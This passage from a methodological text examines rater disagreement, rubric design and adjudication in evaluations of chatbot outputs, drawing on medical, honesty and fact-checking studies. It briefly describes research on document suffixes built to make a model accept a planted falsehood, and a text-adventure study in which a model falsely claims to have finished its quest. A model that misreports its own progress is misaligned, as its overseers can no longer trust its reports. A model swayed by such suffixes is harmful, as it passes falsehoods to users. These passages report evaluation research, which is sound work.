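Two raters who work alone and do not know which system they are judging can still disagree because they read the rule differently. An agreement coefficient cannot show whether this happened, but three studies from 2026 include enough detail about their disputed verdicts to check.

### Unintelligible answers in a study of medical harm

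In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots that give safe medical advice in English also do so in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. They asked five small models that run on ordinary computers and one frontier model (among the most capable available) 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in both languages. Two fluent Hausa speakers without clinical qualifications scored all 128 responses against Nigerian treatment guidelines.

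In this study, "blind" means only that the second rater worked from a sheet without the first rater's scores and that the two did not discuss them. The paper does not mention anyone hiding the models' names. Even without names, the raters could probably have recognised the frontier model, because it wrote fluent Hausa while several of the others produced broken text, Swahili or nothing.

| What the raters judged | Cohen's kappa |
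|---|---|
| Language of the response | 0.98 |
| Quality of the language | 0.89 |
| Hedging | 0.82 |
| Clinical correctness | 0.70 |
| Harm | 0.22 |

The rule listed a required clinical point for each question and several prohibited statements, such as recommending chloroquine for malaria. It did not cover replies that nobody could understand. One question described a child with malaria who could not drink, and the right answer was urgent referral. A rater could call a reply in broken Hausa harmful because the family would not learn that the child needed help, or harmless because the text contained no dangerous advice. The first rater took roughly the former view and the second the latter.

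The two raters gave the same harm verdict on 106 of the 128 responses, or 82.8%. Oladimeji and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the rarity of harm, which does lower kappa for a given raw agreement, but the raters also had very different standards. The published figures are possible only if both raters flagged about four of the same responses and the first rater alone flagged another 21 or 22. Gwet's AC1 would have been 0.78, high enough that the difference in standards might have gone unnoticed.

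Nearly all of the 22 disputes concerned unintelligible or evasive Hausa replies to an emergency. The team then decided that failing to give the urgent instruction in an emergency counts as harm, even if the text is broken, but that unintelligible text in other situations does not. Applying this rule to the 22 responses reduced the small models' harm rate in Hausa from 38% to 25%, or from 23 to 15 of 60 responses. Under the second rater's verdicts, the rate would have been 8% or less.

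Emergencies can explain somewhat fewer of the disputes than the team suggests. Only three of the 12 questions were written as emergencies, so the small models gave 15 Hausa answers to them. At least seven of the 22 disputes must have come from other responses, unless the team counted more questions as emergencies. The rule probably needed a clause on unintelligible text in general.

Oladimeji and colleagues published both harm rates and said that the reliability of the harm verdicts remains 0.22, because relabelling disputed items is not a second measurement. The small models scored well below the frontier model in Hausa by either rater's scores, but whether they were harmful on average depends on the rater. On a scale from −1 (harmful) to 2 (correct), their mean correctness was −0.03 in the main analysis and +0.18 by the second rater's scores. The comparison is also limited because failed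 calls left only eight frontier responses, four in each language.

### Perfect agreement after a second reading

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, studied how five models respond when a question lacks a necessary detail, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?", which omits Geronimo's name. Two authors divided 5,620 responses between them and both scored the same 600. Their scoring sheets hid which model wrote each response, but the raters could tell from the wording which questions lacked a detail.

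In one column, the raters labelled each answer "hedged", "qualified" or "assertive" according to how much uncertainty it expressed. Kappa was 0.498 at first. The raters then re-read the definitions and re-scored the column once, as their protocol allowed, and kappa rose to 1.0 on 359 responses. They may have disagreed at first because "qualified" covered words such as "likely" but was also the default for a plain statement, which many people would call assertive. Once both raters knew the default, the task was close to searching for listed words.

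The agreement score of 1.0 after re-scoring suggests that the definitions are precise enough for two people to apply in the same way. It doesn't establish that two new raters would agree, because the same people re-scored the same responses after finding that they disagreed. The score is also surprisingly high for independent work. If each rater had made independent mistakes on 1% of the responses, the chance of no disagreements in 359 would be less than one in a thousand. The first-round score of 0.498 is better evidence of how raters apply the definitions on a first attempt. Neither score measures whether the categories capture uncertainty. The 75.3% of wrong answers that the study counted as having no hedge include answers containing "likely".

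Under the correctness rule, a reply that only asked for clarification should have counted as "abstained", but both raters marked all 19 such replies in the shared sample as incorrect. Kappa for correctness was 0.853. Before the analysis, Sadi and colleagues checked the labels against the rule and, with an AI assistant's help, recoded 247 replies as abstentions. Those 247 and four responses that hit the length limit account for all 251 abstentions in the final data, so the raters seem never to have used the category. Counting the labels in each category would have revealed this. Without the correction, the error rate on the questions with a missing detail could have been as high as 68%, instead of 52%.

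### Raters who differed in strictness

In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) had a language model play a text adventure and declare whether it had completed its quest. When the model wrongly claimed to have finished, it sometimes gave a speech about what the journey had meant. Raters decided whether such passages met written definitions of, for example, accepting a sacrifice. Bronder, three AI raters and a game designer all judged the same 28 cases.

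| Rater | Cases accepted, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Game designer | 26 |
| Bronder | 21 |
| GLM-5.2 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6, using the designer's screens | 17 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 15 |

All five accepted the same nine cases. Bronder then found that the designer's screens had shown the rules in expert shorthand, with plainer explanations only on an opening page that disappeared. This seemed to explain the designer's leniency, so Bronder had the designer rejudge the nine cases on which they had disagreed, this time with plain-language rules. The designer reversed two of the seven verdicts that had been more lenient than Bronder's and one of the two that had been stricter, and took 2.6 times as long per case. Bronder concluded that the shorthand was not the cause and that raters have their own thresholds for saying yes.

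The test does not support the shorthand explanation, but one person and nine cases are too few to rule it out. GPT-5.6 used the same screens and agreed with Bronder on 24 of the 28 cases, but the plainer explanations stayed in its context throughout, so its result does not show whether the shorthand alone was clear enough. The data do not establish the claim about personal thresholds either, because the rules may not have specified how strong the evidence had to be. An AI coder had selected all 28 cases as likely positives, and the designer agreed with Bronder on 14 of the 16 cases the coder had flagged confidently but on only five of the 12 it had marked as borderline. More examples of borderline cases would therefore have been worth trying before blaming the raters.

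### Whether a better rule would remove the disagreement

Researchers disagree about whether a difference between raters is a fault to fix. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, raters are asked to apply one written view consistently, so a disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. In descriptive annotation, raters are asked for their own views, and a disagreement can be part of the result.

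Researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups and asked each group to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa can measure agreement among more than two raters, corrected for chance.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give a personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

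The short definition produced no more agreement than asking for opinions, so any one-sentence correctness rule may have the same problem. The detailed guidelines made people agree, but this does not show that the guidelines defined hateful posts correctly. Röttger and colleagues also accept that no guidelines can cover every case.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that many items have more than one reasonable rating. They call this rating indeterminacy and object to making raters choose one answer for such items. Suppose raters A and B both think that the 14 outputs they disagreed on could reasonably pass or fail. If A passes such outputs and B fails them, their verdicts conflict 14 times even though their opinions are identical.

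An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, proves that forced choices cannot reveal which answers raters consider reasonable, even if the raters never make mistakes, unless there is an option for every combination of reasonable answers. A yes-or-no question needs only an added "maybe" for cases where both answers are reasonable, though raters may also choose it to avoid a difficult decision. Across 11 rating tasks in the final paper, automated judges chosen for their match to forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using ratings that allowed several answers.

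In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by physicians on whether chatbot responses met written criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences between the 34 criteria explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, so rewriting the worst criteria would probably not help much. But a criterion can be clear for many outputs and ambiguous for another, as "commit" was for the answer about the Sydney Harbour Bridge. This kind of ambiguity would not show up as a difference between criteria.

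Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. This is evidence against the idea that experts disagree mainly because medicine is uncertain, and it suggests that supplying missing facts could reduce disagreement. However, the three categories explain only about 3% of the variation. Borgohain and Mariathas had no repeat ratings, so they could not measure how often physicians would disagree with their own earlier verdicts.

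The prescriptive approach is the better starting point for a correctness score, because readers need to know what "correct" meant. But a detailed rule can settle almost any dispute by stipulating the answer, as the Hausa team's rule did. Agreement after a revision therefore does not prove that only one verdict was defensible.

### A test for telling mistakes from defensible verdicts

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a practical way to separate labelling errors from legitimate disagreement. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label but had to explain each in a sentence. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if no annotator who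 had chosen it still accepted their own explanation for it.

By this test, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the team removed explanations that the annotators who wrote them had rejected. It was 0.69 when the team instead kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Part of the rise is automatic, because deleting rejected labels leaves less to disagree about. A more informative result is the average of 1.5 labels per pair that remained after annotators had checked their own work. The team chose pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed on, so ordinary factual questions should have fewer defensible answers. Some annotators may also have abandoned a reasonable label after reading the others' arguments.

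A two-rater study can adapt this method by having each rater record the clause of the rule that decided each verdict. Some weeks later, a colleague shows both raters the disputed outputs, with the clause recorded for each verdict but without the raters' names, and asks which verdicts the rule allows.

| Second response | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A rater rejects their own reason | Mistake | Correct the verdict |
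| The raters defend different readings of a clause | Gap in the rule | Rewrite the clause |
| The raters need a fact that they were not given | Missing information | Supply it and rate again |
| Both raters accept either verdict | Gap, or more than one defensible verdict | Check what the score is for |

In the last case, the researchers should ask whether the purpose of the evaluation favours one verdict. If the Hausa study was meant to measure whether patients would get urgent care, a garbled reply to an emergency is a failure, and the rule should have included it. If the study was meant to count dangerous statements, the garbled reply is not one. When the purpose favours neither verdict, as when two psychologists value warmth and directness differently in a reply to a depressed patient, the team can keep both verdicts and report the score under each.

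*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates disagreement caused by ambiguity, where raters lack the context to tell what someone meant, from disagreement caused by vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. More context may resolve ambiguity, but it will not define a vague concept. The test can still miss raters' mistakes, because a rater may defend a wrong verdict out of pride or make the same mistake twice.

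### What the rule should contain

A better rule for systems X and Y would have dealt with most foreseeable disputes before rating began. For the question about when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, the rule might contain the following.

| Element | Wording for this question |
|---|---|
| Required content | The answer gives 19 March 1932 as the opening date. |
| Forbidden content | The answer asserts a different opening date. |
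| Several answers | Mentioning another date is acceptable if the answer clearly endorses 19 March. If it endorses none, it is incorrect. |
| Retractions | The last date that the answer endorses counts. |
| Abstentions | "I don't know", or a reply that only asks for clarification, is "not attempted". |
| Format | Any unambiguous way of writing the date is acceptable. |
| Unreadable or empty text | This has its own label. |

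Under this rule, the answer that adds "though some records give 20 March" passes, because it does not endorse the second date. An answer that gives 20 March and then corrects it to 19 March also passes, but one that changes 19 March to 20 March fails. A team could reasonably treat added dates or corrections the opposite way, but it should decide this before it sees the scores.

How a rule treats a response with several answers affects what models gain by guessing. Haas and colleagues mark a response as not attempted if it lists candidates without settling on one. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) marks conflicting answers as incorrect. Under both rules, a model gets no credit for including the right answer somewhere in a list, but the two rules give different error rates.

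Abstentions are easy to define badly. The same voice rule calls a reply "not attempted" only if it meets all of four conditions, which include admitting inability to answer and requesting clarification. Under a literal reading, a plain "I don't know" doesn't qualify because it doesn't request clarification, and a rater could then mark it incorrect for missing critical information. Most raters would guess what the rule meant, but a rule should be clear enough that agreement doesn't depend on both raters guessing the same way.

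Clauses can also conflict. An answer might contain both the required date and a forbidden one, so the rule must state which clause takes priority. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that adding an explicit order of priority and some exemptions made AI judges' verdicts more consistent on 500 scenarios not used to revise the rules. These changes may also help human raters, but the paper did not test that.

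Each criterion should make sense without the others. *Rubricon* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that mentions "the risk-averse stock", which would be clearer if it named the company, WEC Energy. It also advises against phrases like "not listed above", because someone may shuffle the list. Evaluative wording needs care too. In the automated grading that *Autorubric* (2026) examined, disagreement was 27.9% on criteria that asked for critical analysis, compared with 21.5% overall. Numerical thresholds don't guarantee clarity either. Criteria that used them had a disagreement rate of 36.7%, although that figure comes from only 30 judgements.

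Worked examples are most useful close to the boundary, with at least one on each side. For one numerical question, Wei and colleagues accept 115k and 124k but reject 113k, and count "around 100k" as not attempted. *SealQA* (2025) uses similar examples for a question about Barack Obama's children. It marks "Malia" incorrect because a name is missing and "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" incorrect because it adds a false name, so raters know that a partly correct list fails.

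### How to revise the rule

Nobody can foresee every borderline case. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed that people needed criteria to grade outputs but had to grade outputs to work out their criteria. As they graded, they added criteria for new kinds of mistakes and reinterpreted existing criteria, which the paper calls criteria drift. These changes belong in the pilot, before the researchers freeze the rule.

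The choice of pilot outputs matters because a rule can penalise good answers or pass bad ones. *EverydayBench* (2026) tested its criteria on good and bad outputs and revised them until unusual but valid answers passed and known failures lost points. A pilot for the Hausa study would have needed some broken and empty replies, which rule writers focused on medical mistakes could easily leave out.

Revising a rule only until raters agree is risky. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a language model rewrite the clauses that most divided five AI judges. On a set of news summaries, alpha among the judges rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change (−0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by the study's preset standards. The rewriting model was given no human ratings, so a person who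 knew what the score was for might have done better.

Small edits can also change what a rule measures. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reduced disagreement among AI interpreters to nearly zero for five rules. One original rule prohibited a model from promoting or condoning certain content, but the revision required it to "discourage and oppose" that content, so a neutral answer that satisfied the original would violate the revision. Applying both versions to the same clear cases can reveal such changes. The verdicts should stay the same unless the team meant to change them.

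A version history lets readers judge revisions to the rule. It should give the date and exact wording of each change, the outputs that prompted it, and whether the people who made it knew the scores or which system had written those outputs. If the rule changes after rating has started, the team should apply the new version to every output it could affect, including those the raters agreed on. The Hausa team describes relabelling only the 22 disputed responses, so if both raters had passed a garbled reply to an emergency, it would have kept its old label. The history should also preserve the original verdicts, as Sadi and colleagues did for all 247 replies they recoded. Two people who took no part in the revision can then test the new wording, as two new annotators did for *ShiJianBench*.

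## Studies of how disagreements are resolved

Raters disagree on some outputs even when a rule is detailed, but scoring usually requires one label per output. Researchers can resolve these disagreements in several ways or leave them unresolved. Each method depends on a different assumption.

| Method | What happens to a disputed output | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion to consensus | The raters talk until they agree | The better argument wins, not the more confident rater |
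| Third rater | Another person judges it and decides | That person is accurate on outputs that divided the first two |
| Majority vote | Three or more people judge every output | Raters are equally reliable and make unrelated mistakes |
| Senior expert | An experienced person decides | Seniority brings accuracy under this particular rule |
| Weighting | A statistical model favours the rater it estimates to be more accurate | The verdicts contain enough information to estimate accuracy |
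| Keeping both verdicts | The team reports results under each | Readers can work with a range |
| Exclusion | The team drops it from the score | Disputed outputs resemble the rest |

Majority voting is the easiest method to run. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) notes that it treats all annotators as equally skilled and their mistakes as random, but still calls it a strong baseline against more complex methods. Two raters who disagree have no majority, so a team needs a third verdict on at least the disputed outputs. If the third rater works independently, judging only the disputes gives the same labels as judging everything, because a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. Raters A and B disagreed on 14 of 200 outputs, so having the third rater judge only those takes 414 verdicts in total instead of 600.

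A vote can also overrule the one rater who knows better. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) raises this objection for subjective labels, where annotators with relevant experience may be a small minority. It also applies to factual questions, for instance if only one of three doctors knows that a recommended dose has changed. Weighting raters by estimated accuracy, as in Dawid and Skene's model, could give that doctor more influence, but it does little when there are only two raters. The model uses only the verdicts, so it has to give the same label to every output that rater A passed and rater B failed.

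In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) each scored 4,134 chatbot replies from 0 to 3 for how far reassurance had replaced useful help, without knowing which model had written them. They discussed only gaps of two points or more and kept both scores for each reply. A reply counted as a failure if the two scores averaged at least 2. This rule favours the model whenever one rater gives a 1 and the other a 2, because the average is only 1.5. Ariel and Laban recalculated the results using the lower score and then the higher score, and the models stayed in the same order. With pass-or-fail verdicts, a team can similarly report results for each rater, for example that the systems scored 80% by A's verdicts and 77% by B's.

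Excluding disputed outputs is harder to justify in an evaluation than in training. *Predicting worker disagreement for more effective crowd labeling* found that removing disputed tweets improved a program trained to recognise sentiment, while collecting more labels for those tweets did not. A program may well learn better from clear examples, but a test without unclear ones doesn't measure how a system handles the harder cases that users will also give it.

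### How much adjudication can gain

Suppose two raters are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. They are both right on 81% of outputs and both wrong on 1%, and they dispute the other 18%. If s is the share of disputes that the team settles correctly, then

share of labels that are right = 0.81 + 0.18s

| How the team settles disputes | s | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
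| Coin toss, or always siding with the same rater | 0.5 | 90% |
| Third rater who finds disputed outputs harder | 0.7 | 93.6% |
| Third rater who is right 90% of the time on them | 0.9 | 97.2% |
| Perfect adjudicator | 1 | 99% |

A majority vote of three such raters would also be 97.2% accurate. Discussion is more accurate than this only if the rater who is right prevails more than nine times in ten. The 93.6% figure may be more realistic for a third rater, because outputs that two people disagree on are often difficult for anyone.

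Even with a perfect adjudicator, only 99% of the labels would be correct, because both raters agree on the wrong label for the other 1% of outputs and nobody sends agreements to adjudication. Excluding all disputed outputs would make 98.8% of the remaining labels correct, but would discard 18% of the outputs.

The limit is lower if the raters tend to make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, they disagree on only 9% of outputs, half as many as if their errors were independent. But they are both wrong on 5.5%, so even a perfect adjudicator can get only 94.5% of the labels right.

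Whether agreed judgements are checked matters especially when one of the two raters is the system under test. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with the people who grade eye photographs for a national screening programme. For images that did not go to adjudication, the study treated the grade on which the algorithm and the human grader agreed as correct, so any mistake they shared counted as a correct answer for both.

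### Agreement before and after adjudication

An agreement coefficient computed after adjudication is misleading, because settling disputes creates agreement. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) examined how papers report their human labelling. One team had discussed its disagreements but had not reported its agreement from before the discussion, and the study treated this as a borderline case.

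Comparing a rater's labels with the final labels is misleading if that rater helped to produce the final labels. For example, three independent raters who are each right 60% of the time will each match their majority vote 76% of the time. Reporting that 76% as accuracy would overstate each rater's accuracy by 16 percentage points.

Ho and colleagues reported agreement before and after adjudication in their study of document suffixes, short strings meant to make a model accept a falsehood planted in a document. Kappa between their human rater and an automated scorer, Qwen3-32B, rose from 0.960 to 0.975 after discussion changed 19 of the human labels. This implies that disagreement fell from roughly 1.7% to 1.1%. These figures compare a person with a program, so they are not evidence that two people would agree as closely.

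In 13 of the 19 cases, the rater had originally judged that a model accepted the falsehood even without the added string. One was the reply about Adobe Illustrator, which added that the BBC "was initially involved". The other six answers gave neither the planted claim nor the truth, such as "Nigeria" when the document said Niger. The 13 changes follow the written rule that an answer giving the true fact instead does not count as accepting the false one. But they also helped the paper's argument, because the original labels would have put the rate without the string slightly above the reported zero. Readers can check this in the published original labels.

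Three groups of people checked the test questions in *SAFETUTORS*, a safety test for AI tutors (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026). Fleiss' kappa was 0.82 for students checking the science, 0.74 for experienced teachers checking the type of risk, and 0.69 for online workers. After discussion, voting and decisions by a senior researcher, 91.3% of the questions had consistent final labels. That percentage describes the finished dataset, so the kappas are a better guide to how closely new raters would agree.

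### Discussion compared with voting

Much of the early evidence comes from doctors grading photographs of the retina for diabetic damage. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded images alone, then discussed each image they disagreed on until all three agreed. Measured against this consensus, individual specialists had found 74% to 82% of the moderate or worse cases and their majority vote had found 88.1%; discussion revealed the other 11.9%.

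This does not prove that the consensus was right, because the same three people produced both sets of grades and never discussed an image they had all misjudged in the same way. The kinds of mistake are better evidence. A specialist reviewed 193 images on which the consensus differed from the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, and the most common causes were missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels (36%), and image artifacts such as dust spots (20%). Graders can point these out to each other in a discussion but not in a vote. The specialists also agreed on more precise boundaries between grades as they went, so some of the gain came from a clearer rule.

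The choice of labels also affected how much sharper images appeared to improve the algorithm. Krause and colleagues scored it on a scale where 1 means it ranks every diseased eye above every healthy one. For mild or worse disease, sharper images raised the score from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus labels, but by less than about 0.01 against the majority-vote labels. A team with only the majority-vote labels might have concluded that sharper images hardly helped.

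Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, tested instead whether three grading methods give the same grades when repeated. The methods were majority rule, two readers with a senior adjudicator, and a single reader. Experienced readers used each method to grade 129 eyes on a 12-step scale, then repeated the procedure. Weighted kappa was above 0.8 for all three methods and highest for majority rule. But majority rule left 11% of eyes ungradable, compared with 1.5% for the other two, and the team preferred two readers with an adjudicator. The problem of ungradable cases may matter less for correctness verdicts, because three pass-or-fail votes always produce a majority. The study had no independent record of the right grades, so it measured reliability but not accuracy.

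Tasks with known answers give a better test of accuracy. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) asked online workers whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. The official guidelines are more complicated than the question. For example, they let a reader conclude that a national official lives in the country, but not that a city official lives in the city. Workers first answered alone, and then pairs who disagreed argued in a chat window.

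| | Live discussion | Reading one written counterargument |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in average accuracy | 16.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Average working time per dispute | 225 seconds | 14 seconds |

Chen and colleagues say that voting and weighted voting without argument level off at about 65% accuracy on similar questions. More votes cannot help when most people misread a question in the same way. If each worker has a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote of three workers is right only 35% of the time. In a discussion, one person who understands the guideline can persuade the others. In a separate word puzzle with many possible answers, discussion raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%.

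These large gains come from small experiments. The first task used 23 questions chosen for their difficulty, and the puzzle used seven questions and 12 workers. The 65% for voting came from earlier work, not from a group in the same experiment. The workers had also passed a test on the rules and practised recognising good arguments, and each rule had a short name they could cite. Two raters who simply talk over their disputes may gain less.

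At 225 seconds each, the 14 disputes between A and B would take under an hour, so the extra time would matter little. Chen and colleagues recommend saving discussion for difficult work such as building test sets. When the aim is to train a model, they suggest, money may be better spent on more labels, even if they are imperfect.

### Deference in discussion

Discussion can also produce agreement because one person gives in. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) tried to limit this. They had online workers discuss, in groups of three with one dissenter each, whether product reviews were sarcastic or whether a sentence stated a fact about a person and a place. Members used pseudonyms, held the discussion in writing and gave their final answers privately, with the option of choosing "irresolvable" instead of either label.

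Across 308 groups, some of which had lost a member, disputes were more likely to end in agreement when one member wrote much more than another. The others may have deferred to a dominant member, or one person may have given a good explanation and left the others with nothing to add. Groups split two to one reached agreement less often than pairs split one to one. This fits deference less well, because a lone dissenter should feel more pressure than a member of an even pair, but the difference could also arise because three people have to agree instead of two.

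Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that discussion can raise accuracy, but they did not treat agreement as the goal. They cite Nemeth's research on jurors, in which requiring a unanimous verdict made jurors change their minds more often and feel more confident in the result. Confidence is a poor sign of accuracy if the procedure itself creates it. Schaekermann and colleagues may also have encouraged agreement by promising a bonus when everyone in a group chose the expert's answer.

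As safeguards, each of the two raters can write down a reason before the discussion, give a final verdict privately afterwards, and leave the dispute open for a third person if neither is convinced. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) has participants finish with a guideline for similar cases instead of a verdict on a single case.

*Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (2019) compared panels of retina specialists who met in person with panels who reviewed disputed images remotely, taking turns until they agreed. The remote system was a reliable alternative to meeting in person, and panels needed fewer rounds when a rubric made them grade specific features instead of only the overall severity. Recording which clause of the written rules led to each correctness verdict could similarly help raters of language-model outputs agree in fewer rounds.

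### Looking for errors that nobody disputed

None of these methods detects mistakes that raters share. To find some of these, *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) added a language model that searched for errors the human annotators had missed. The researchers collected 541 chatbot responses to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, and split them into sections at the line breaks. They analysed the 1,741 sections that every annotator agreed contained a factual claim.

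The first-pass annotators were medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers. They rated each response as a whole and then marked errors section by section. They disagreed on 402 sections, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.15. They were unanimous on the other 1,339 sections, but reported an error in just six of them.

Cecil and Freedman then asked GPT-5 to look for factual errors in the same sections. They sent 834 sections to adjudication for the following reasons.

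| Why the section went to adjudication | Sections |
|---|---|
| First-pass annotators disagreed | 402 |
| Only the automated finder reported an error | 389 |
| The chatbot's prompt had asked for a false claim, but nobody reported one | 35 |
| Annotators reported an error that the finder missed | 8 |

General practitioners and professional fact-checkers adjudicated the pool of sections separately. The doctors judged each section, read the comments from the annotators and the finder, and could then revise their judgement. The fact-checkers also had to find published evidence. The doctors found errors in 692 sections and the fact-checkers in 596.

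An individual first-pass annotator found only 21% of the errors the doctors labelled and 20% of those the fact-checkers labelled. When annotators did report an error, the doctors agreed 87% of the time. The annotators' main weakness was therefore missing errors rather than raising false alarms. Most of the longer responses that annotators had rated fully accurate contained at least one section with an error, so reading a response as a whole was not a good substitute for checking its parts.

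Some of these misses reflect a difference in the rules. Under the first-pass guidelines, annotators did not have to verify references, while the doctors could count a wrong or nonexistent publication as a minor error. Comments about citations appeared on 21% of the sections that the doctors marked wrong, and comments about missing information on 22%. The difference in rules cannot explain all the misses, because comments about other medical information were the most common (51%), and doctors called 35% of sections seriously wrong before reading any comments.

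The doctors were not a reliable standard either. Two of them judged 114 of the sections and agreed on 81%, but alpha was only 0.05 (95% interval −0.12 to 0.27). Both found an error in 90 sections, neither found one in two, and they disagreed on 22. When one doctor found no error, the other agreed only about 15% of the time. The two shared "no error" verdicts are hardly more than the one or two expected by chance. The doctors' labels therefore support the claim that errors were common in the pool, but a single doctor's "no error" verdict is weak evidence that a section had none. Fact-checkers agreed on 67% of the sections that two of them judged.

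The automated finder's apparent quality, measured by precision and recall, depended heavily on the choice of reference labels. Precision is the share of its reported errors that the reference labels confirm, and recall is the share of known errors that it reported.

| Reference labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous first-pass labels only, with disputed sections excluded | 2% | 83% |
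| First-pass labels with doctors' adjudication | 90% | 71% |
| First-pass labels with fact-checkers' adjudication | 90% | 80% |

The finder's output was the same in all three rows. Under the unanimous labels there were only six errors to find, so nearly everything it reported counted as a false alarm. A team that had excluded disputes and trusted unanimous verdicts would have discarded a useful tool.

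The 90% is probably somewhat too high, because the finder had helped to choose which sections the adjudicators saw. Cecil and Freedman tested this by running GPT-5 nine more times with the same prompt. Median precision fell to 82% against the doctors' labels and 81% against the fact-checkers', still far above 2%. The true precision could be higher, because some of the new reports may have been real errors in sections that nobody had adjudicated.

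A more serious concern is that the comments may have influenced the adjudicators. Doctors reported an error in 65% of their initial judgements, and in another 20% after reading the comments. They had first said they needed more research in 12% of cases, almost all of which became errors, and another 8% changed from "no error" to an error. An error marked at either step counted, even if the doctor later withdrew it, so the comments could raise the error rate but not lower it. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a convincing but wrong comment could mislead an adjudicator. They intended the comments to supply useful information, and a doctor may well have overlooked something that a comment pointed out. The 65% is the safer figure for how often doctors found errors unprompted.

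Cecil and Freedman also caution that the pool was not a random sample, so it cannot show how often adjudicators would agree on ordinary sections. About 900 sections that nobody had flagged kept their original labels without review. If a fifth of those contained errors, first-pass recall would fall from 21% to about 17%. Adjudicating a random sample of them, mixed in with the flagged sections and without comments, would have tested for missed errors and for any tendency of the adjudicators to find errors too readily. The study also used a single prompt for the finder and cannot separate slips, such as clicking the wrong button, from real differences of opinion.

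To see whether other datasets also contain overlooked errors, Cecil and Freedman applied the method to MedExpert, a set of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health that other researchers had labelled. The finder reported errors in 65 sections that those researchers had treated as correct, and doctors confirmed 51 of them (78%). Some were minor, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a test in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb. Others could cause harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal afterwards.

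The doctors also reviewed 59 sections that MedExpert's annotators had marked as wrong and the finder had passed, and saw no error in 27 of them. The doctors used a broader definition of error than the annotators, and Cecil and Freedman say the result is not an audit of MedExpert under its own rules. But a broader definition should have led the doctors to confirm more of MedExpert's errors, so the 27 reversals suggest real differences in judgement or mistakes by one side.

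## Human agreement as a yardstick for automated graders

Cecil and Freedman's error finder helped people check outputs. Many teams go further and let a language model give the verdicts, because expert raters are slow and expensive. To justify this, they usually compare how often the automated grader agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. The argument is that if the two rates are about equal, replacing a person with the grader loses nothing, because a second person would have agreed no more often.

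For scores between 0 and 1, the two figures are

human-to-human agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

human-to-grader agreement = average of 1 − |H − G|

where H₁ and H₂ are two people's scores for the same output, H is any one person's score and G is the grader's. With pass-or-fail verdicts, scored 1 and 0, both are simply raw agreement. Raters A and B agreed on 93% of the outputs from systems X and Y. If a grader matched A on 184 of the 200 outputs and B on 180, its figure would be 364 out of 400, or 91%, two points below what researchers often call the human ceiling.

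### When equal agreement means equal accuracy

Suppose each person is right with probability p, the grader is right with probability g, and nobody's errors are related. Then

human-to-grader agreement − human-to-human agreement = (2p − 1)(g − p)

If people do better than chance, the difference is zero only when the grader is exactly as accurate as they are. Under these assumptions the argument is sound, and it doesn't require knowing the right answers. But the factor 2p − 1 shrinks as people become less reliable.

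| Accuracy of each person | Human-to-human agreement | Agreement with a grader ten points less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 81.5% |
| 80% | 68% | 62% |
| 60% | 52% | 50% |

The grader in the last row chooses each verdict by coin toss, yet its score is within two points of the human figure. A few hundred verdicts would usually be too few to detect a gap that small, so a poor grader is hard to identify when human agreement is low.

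### Preferences compared with factual checks

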